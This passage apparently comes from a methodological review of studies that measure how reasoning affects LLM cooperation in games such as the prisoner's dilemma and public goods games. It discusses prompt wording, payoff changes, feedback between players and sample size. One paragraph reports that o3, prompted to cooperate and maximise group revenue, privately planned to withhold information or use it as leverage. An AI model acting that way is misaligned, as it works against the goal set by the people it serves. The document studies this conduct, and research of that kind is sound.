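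Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, used the flipped dilemma to test GPT-4o and the open model Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. Each model played 20 times with an instruction to think step by step and 20 times without it. The prompt described a repeated game, but Ong recorded only the first round.

When the prompt named the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, both models chose "cooperate" every time, before and after the payoff flip, with and without reasoning. After the flip, "cooperate" was the selfish choice, and if both players chose it, each would serve three years in prison instead of one. Counting how often the models chose "cooperate" would therefore have shown perfect cooperation. The models' reasoning described tit for tat, which starts with cooperation, but didn't adjust it to the new payoffs.

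Another version called the game a "competition", named the options X and Y, and replaced years in prison with lost dollars. The table gives the share of runs in which the model chose Y, which was the selfish option in the standard game (Ong's "defection") and the mutually beneficial one in the flipped game.

| | Standard | Flipped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0.25 | 0.70 | 45 |
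| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.05 | 1.00 | 95 |
| Mistral-Nemo, no reasoning | 0.00 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning | 0.11 | 0.75 | 64 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o's response to the flip 50 points larger, with a margin of error of about 29. It made Mistral-Nemo's response 26 points smaller, with a margin of about 27, so the decrease could be due to chance. One of Mistral-Nemo's explanations included the claim that it was best to play randomly, which would weaken any response to the payoffs.

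For GPT-4o, responding more to the payoffs meant cooperating more. Reasoning raised its choice of the mutually beneficial option from 75% to 95% in the standard game and from 70% to 100% in the flipped one. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, reasoning had made the same model much less cooperative. The difference may come from repetition, since cooperating in the first round can lead to higher payoffs later. Ong's reasoning prompt also included instructions to plan ahead and use "Theory of Mind" (thinking about what the other player thinks), which may have encouraged cooperation.

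With a third wording, reasoning may have had the opposite effect. This prompt didn't name the game but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". After the flip, GPT-4o switched to "defect", now the mutually beneficial option, in 70% of runs without reasoning and 35% with it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06). In its reasoning, GPT-4o identified the game as the prisoner's dilemma but then wrote that a lone defector goes free, when a lone defector in the flipped game serves five years.

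*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a similar problem in repeated games. When models chose irrationally, they had often settled on a hypothesis too early, and that commitment then reinforced itself. More reasoning could therefore entrench a misreading instead of correcting it.

A model can also respond to payoffs without understanding them. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged, much like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling the payoffs substantially shifted the cooperation rates of five commercial models. In preliminary trials, Li and Shirado similarly found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more points to give. A good test of understanding therefore needs to include changes that shouldn't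 affect the model's choice, such as rescaling, as well as changes that should.

### Right answers, unchanged contributions

A model may also work out the payoffs correctly but not use the result. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six identical models played a game modelled on climate change. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

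A player who contributes 2 every round in a successful group ends with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player ends with an average of

40 × (1 − p)

This is 36 units at a risk of 10%, 20 at 50%, and 4 at 90%. So groups do best on average by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and by just reaching the target when it is above 50%.

In separate calls that didn't affect the game, the researchers asked one player in each group which of these two outcomes had the higher average payoff. The table compares that player's answers with its contributions. If the player always answered correctly, the left column would go from 100% to 0%.

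| Model | Says contributing nothing pays more (10% → 90% risk) | Units contributed (10% → 90% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 0% | 20.2 → 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 3% | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% → 7% | 20.0 → 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% → 100% | 18.0 → 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% → 67% | 32.8 → 34.4 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna changed their answers almost completely as the risk rose, but hardly changed their contributions.

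This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a player that strongly dislikes risk might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But risk aversion can't explain why some models contributed when the risk was zero. Contributing then costs the player money and protects nobody, so even a generous player has no reason to do it. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but Claude contributed 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4. An experimenter who measured only contributions would have called these four models cooperative.

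Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt a model to calculate, while a request to act triggers a default such as splitting the target equally. If so, reasoning before acting could lower contributions by leading the model to calculate before it decides. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it never compares the same model with and without reasoning, and the Qwen and Grok versions are non-thinking ones. To test it directly, researchers could have the model compare the payoffs in the same reply as its contribution, just before it chooses.

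### When the prompt gives no goal

Huynh and colleagues used a standard prompt that gave the players no goal. They also ran a version in neutral language, without words such as "disaster", and then added a sentence saying that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". These are the average contributions at zero risk.

| Model | Neutral wording, no goal | Neutral wording, selfish goal |
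|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Once they had a goal, Claude and Gemini could evidently tell that contributing was pointless. Their earlier contributions came from how they acted without a goal, rather than from failing to understand the game. But the goal didn't make them weigh the size of the risk, and both still contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk (7.7 units) to a fair share at 90% (20.1).

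Reasoning might have the same effect as that added sentence. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o's reasoning referred to its own self-interest unprompted. The fall in its contributions may therefore reflect a goal introduced during reasoning, as well as better analysis of the payoffs.

But a model can identify the selfish choice without making it. In a public goods game in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), one model wrote that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing, then contributed $20 of its $100.

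Counting selfish arguments in reasoning traces is informative only if the prompt did not tell the model what goal to pursue. Kundu and colleagues had a language model label traces in which a player pursued "the highest possible personal payoff", but their prompt had told the players to maximise their own points, so a trace with that label may just show a model following instructions.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by stating the goal. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) did this with separate instructions, one to maximise the model's score and another to do so as cooperatively as possible. Such instructions change behaviour. In the trust games of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models generally exchanged less money when told to be selfish, and more when told to be unselfish, than when given neither instruction.

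The most informative design would test the same model with and without reasoning, telling it in some runs to maximise its own points and in others to maximise the group's. In a one-round dilemma, if reasoning helps the model understand the payoffs, it should cooperate less under the first goal and more under the second. If reasoning lowered cooperation even under the group goal, better understanding couldn't be the explanation.

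Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave models a group goal but did not switch reasoning on and off. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed to complete tasks. The researchers prompted them to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. Sending information carried no penalty for the sender, so a selfish agent had no direct reason to withhold it.

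To separate willingness from ability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of the best possible output when software sent all the information that agents requested, so it could clearly do the task. Output was only 15.2% when software made the requests and o3 decided whether to send the information. In 39.3% of its private thoughts, o3 explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, although the rules included no trading. Paying a small bonus for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output in the ordinary version of the task.

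A better understanding of the payoffs can't easily explain o3's behaviour, because withholding earned it nothing and worked against its stated goal. It seems to have treated the task as a negotiation. However, the experiment doesn't perfectly separate willingness from ability. The smaller o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary version, but its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% of the maximum when the software made every request for it. It may have struggled with the number of requests rather than refused them.

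Not all reasoning models withhold information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, reached 99.1% of the best possible output when software made the requests.

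## How do opponents, repetition and sampling change the estimate?

When an experimenter turns on reasoning for every player in a repeated game, each player's partners and their shared history change too. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment given to one subject affects another subject's outcome. Because of interference, the measured difference in cooperation combines the direct effect of reasoning on a player's choice with the other players' reactions to that choice.

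### How a small difference grows

Suppose two players follow tit for tat, but whenever one is about to cooperate there is a small probability s that it defects instead. After round one, a player therefore cooperates only if its partner cooperated in the previous round and it doesn't slip. If both players have the same s, each one's cooperation rate in round t is

(1 − s)ᵗ

In this invented example, s is 1% for a player that answers directly and 5% for one that reasons.

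| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player reasons | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Both players reason | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| Only one reasons: that player | 95% | 84% | 74% |
| Only one reasons: its partner | 99% | 88% | 74% |

Reasoning adds only 4 points to the chance of a slip, but retaliation widens the gap between the top two rows from 4 points in round one to about 30 in round ten. In the mixed pair, the two players cooperate equally often by round ten, so someone comparing them at that point would wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect.

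The 30-point gap is the right number for predicting what happens if every agent in a market starts to reason. But to measure how reasoning affects a single choice, an experimenter has to keep the partner's behaviour fixed.

### Mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1

In Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods game, four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 of a possible 4,000 points and four o1 players earned 740. These earnings imply contribution rates of about 98% and 19%. The gap of roughly 80 percentage points is hardly larger than the 76-point gap between the two models in a single round. Feedback had little chance to change contributions, because the GPT-4o players almost never met a free rider and the o1 players started near 20% and stayed there.

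The feedback appears in groups that mix GPT-4o and o1. Groups with two players of each started at 57.5% cooperation, almost exactly the average of the two models' single-round rates, and then settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed slightly more alongside GPT-4o than with copies of itself, so the two models' behaviour became more alike, as in the invented pair. A group's total earnings therefore reflect both the points o1 kept and the points GPT-4o stopped contributing in response.

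o1 also earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds. An experimenter who looked only at individual earnings within mixed groups might conclude that reasoning pays, even though every added o1 player made the group poorer.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, but experimenters can avoid this problem by building mixed groups from one model. *The Memory Curse* mixed agents that could see two past rounds with copies that could see eighty. In the trust game, the long-memory copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 points less than its short-memory partner. The same design would work with one copy that reasons and one that doesn't. The trust game's two roles have different payoffs, so the copies should take turns in each role.

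### Opponents that follow a fixed rule

Affonso had models play against simple programs, including thirteen for the prisoner's dilemma, so that every model would face the same opponents. Programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random remove the feedback completely, because their moves don't depend on the model's. Tit for tat still reacts to the model, as does grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then always defects. The moves these two programs make can therefore differ from one model to another, even though their rules are fixed.

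The choice of programs also affects the result. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, a player's totals are as follows:

| Opponent | Cooperate every round | Defect every round | Best plan for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | Defect every round (50) |
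| Always defects | 0 | 10 | Defect every round (10) |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 14 | Cooperate nine times, then defect (32) |

A selfish player that knows which opponent it faces should cooperate 90% of the time against tit for tat and never against the other two. If reasoning helps a model recognise its opponent, it could raise cooperation against one opponent and lower it against another, and the average would depend on how many programs of each kind the experimenter included.

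*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* followed this process in a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. In one 30-round game against a program that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the rest. Against tit for tat, it often mistook its opponent for one that always defects, increasingly so as mutual defections accumulated, and it kept defecting when cooperating would have earned it more. Tit for tat defects only in response to a defection, so the model's own moves had created the misleading evidence.

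Affonso's counts allow a rough check for feedback in the two thinking comparisons that showed almost no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 50.1% of the time with thinking off and 49.9% with it on, so a change in their behaviour can't have masked an effect of thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's opponents had cooperated slightly more with thinking on, at 42.0% compared with 39.3% with it off. If they had cooperated 40% of the time in both modes, the model's cooperation in these rounds would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 3.

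### Giving every model the same past

An experimenter can remove feedback by supplying the history and asking for only one new decision. Liu and colleagues did this in a public goods game to compare models at two stages of training. They used the same saved records of earlier games for both checkpoints and collected 32 answers per record in each condition. Some prompts showed the record and others hid it. Some said that this was the final round, and others said that there was a 99% chance of another. The table gives average contribution rates over seven lineages.

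| Round described as | Checkpoint | Record hidden | Record shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | After demonstrations | 58.2% | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| Continuing | After preferences or rewards | 63.4% | 41.4% | −22.0 |
| Final | After demonstrations | 51.5% | 35.8% | −15.7 |
| Final | After preferences or rewards | 46.6% | 34.6% | −12.0 |

Seeing the record lowered contributions in every row. The later checkpoint reacted more strongly when the game might continue, and the earlier one when the round was final. This reversal is 9.4 points, but its 97.5% interval runs from −24.3 to +2.5, so it may be due to chance.

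The models reacted to earlier rounds even in the final round, when selfish models would have little reason to. Contributing then costs the same whatever happened before, and nobody can reward or punish the choice later. The models may have been repaying past behaviour or continuing a pattern in the text. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could account for some of the change.

If an experimenter switched thinking on and off in one model, such records would show the direct effect of thinking only for the histories the experimenter chose. Records from groups that don't reason may contain few defections, and reasoning might change precisely how a model reacts to defection. It would be safer to use records from both groups that reason and groups that don't.

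### When does the game end?

A selfish player's problem depends on how long the game lasts. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more. If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, they can work back from the last one, which is called backward induction. Nothing follows round ten, so both should defect there. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so both should defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one.

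*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a donation game, in which a donor can give up c to help another player. In the last round, giving earns the donor −c and keeping earns 0. If everyone will defect in all later rounds regardless, the donor faces the same comparison in every earlier round. The argument holds only if players expect each other to reason this way. As the earlier table showed, a selfish player facing a tit-for-tat program should cooperate until the last round.

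An uncertain ending can make cooperation worthwhile. Let δ be the probability of another round after each one, and suppose the partner plays grim trigger. With R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator and P for mutual defection, the expected totals are

cooperate always: R / (1 − δ)

defect always: T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In Affonso's standard game this threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 50%. With a 99% chance of another round, as in *The Memory Curse*, the same payoffs would give 300 points for cooperating and 104 for defecting. Better reasoning should therefore make a selfish model defect in a one-round game, but could make it cooperate when another round is likely.

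Li and Shirado's single-round prompts don't rule out future interaction or say how likely it is. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner, who never cooperates again after one defection, is in a player's own interest if the probability of another round is at least 50%. In their public goods game the threshold is one third, if the other three players all stop contributing after one defection. A model has to guess whether the probability is above the threshold. If o1 assumes that there is only one round and GPT-4o assumes a continuing relationship, they will choose differently even if they have the same goal and calculate equally well. Stating the probability in the prompt would rule out this explanation.

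Models differ widely in how they respond to a known ending. In Affonso's games, which announce ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 47% to 1.5%. Both took the first step of backward induction, since they cooperated rarely or never in the last round, but they didn't extend the same reasoning back to the first round. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't take the first step, cooperating 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten.

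*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a public good when the game had no fixed end, but didn't defect in an announced last round. The models seem to have reacted to the general type of game without reasoning backward from its last round.

The effect of expecting another round also depends on the game. Liu and colleagues gave models scripted histories and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. On a scale of 0 to 100, the chance of another round increased restraint in the common-pool game by 15 points and lowered claims in the traveler's dilemma by 13. It made almost no difference on average in the public goods game.

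Researchers can also apply the wrong standard to a game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier paper by the same researchers, which compared cooperation in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the prediction from backward induction. The prompts had not told the models when the game would end, so their cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through the last round were not evidence of poor reasoning.

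### What a hundred runs measure

Li and Shirado ran one prompt 100 times for each model and game, which is enough to estimate the cooperation rate under that prompt to within about 10 percentage points at worst. Repeating one prompt can't show how much the rate would change under another wording, and the change can be large. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded a bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

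Suppose the effect of reasoning varies between wordings with a standard deviation of τ. An experimenter tests k wordings and divides N runs per condition equally among them. If cooperation rates are near p, the margin of error for the average effect is about

1.96 × √(τ²/k + 2p(1 − p)/N)

The table takes p as 50% and an invented τ of 15 points.

| Wordings | Runs with and without reasoning | Margin of error in points |
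|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 each | ±33 |
| 1 | 10,000 each | ±29 |
| 20 | 100 each | ±15 |
| 20 | 2,000 each | ±7 |

Doing a hundred times as many runs with a single wording barely narrows the margin of error. Dividing the original 100 runs among 20 wordings halves it and lets the experimenter estimate τ, which is impossible with one wording.

The same reasoning applies to models. The table below shows the average falls in cooperation for Li and Shirado's five model pairs. In the middle column, the runs are the sample. In the last column, the five pairs are a sample of all the pairs researchers could have tested.

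| Game | Average fall in points | Margin, runs as units | Margin, model pairs as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 55.8 | ±2.2 | ±60.0 |
| Public goods | 53.4 | ±3.3 | ±47.2 |
| Dictator (share given) | 19.1 | ±1.4 | ±16.2 |

In the public goods game, for example, cooperation fell by 76, 98, 23, 6 and 64 points across the five model pairs. The standard deviation of these falls is 38, so the standard error is 38/√5 = 17. With only five pairs, the margin is 2.78 standard errors, or 47 points. The middle column is right for claims about only these ten models and this prompt. The last column is better for claims about reasoning models in general, and its interval for the prisoner's dilemma includes zero.

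These wide margins are rough, because the five uneven numbers don't follow a bell curve and the pairs aren't a random sample. A simpler test is to count how many pairs moved in each direction, and all five cooperated less with reasoning. If cooperation were equally likely to rise or fall in each pair, independently of the others, all five would move in the same direction, up or down, one time in 16.

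Games can also be treated as the sampled units. The 4.7-point margin of error for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Affonso's data is calculated as if every trial were independent, although the trials come from only ten games. If the effect of thinking varied between games with a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate for cooperation games in general would have a margin of error of about 7 points, even with unlimited trials of those ten games.

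More runs also can't correct answers that the software records wrongly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited replies to 1,024 tokens, and some models reached the limit before answering. The software then silently entered a fixed move. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from cut-off replies by reasoning models. In a social dilemma, such an error could look like an effect of reasoning if the fixed move was "defect".

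### Changes near 0% and 100%

Part of the spread between models comes from where they start. DeepSeek-V3, at 3% in the prisoner's dilemma, had almost no room to fall.

Odds, the cooperation rate divided by the defection rate, are one way to compare models with different starting rates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions fell from 99% to 93%, its odds fell from 99 to about 13, a factor of roughly 7.5. The same factor can produce very different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting rate.

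| Cooperation without reasoning | After dividing the odds by 7.5 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 6 |
| 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 3% | 0.4% | 2.6 |

Claude's 6-point fall might reflect as strong a shift towards keeping points as a 38-point fall in a less generous model. But the 7.5-fold difference in odds depends on a single refusal in 100 runs without thinking. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 62, which is consistent with either no effect or a very large one. Odds also don't give a usable comparison when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as several of Li and Shirado's are.

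A better solution is to avoid the limits by choosing the payoffs in a pilot. An experimenter can try several payoffs, choose ones at which the model cooperates about half the time without reasoning, and then collect new data for both conditions. Reusing the pilot runs would bias the comparison, because a rate that landed near 50% partly by luck will tend to move away from 50% in new runs.
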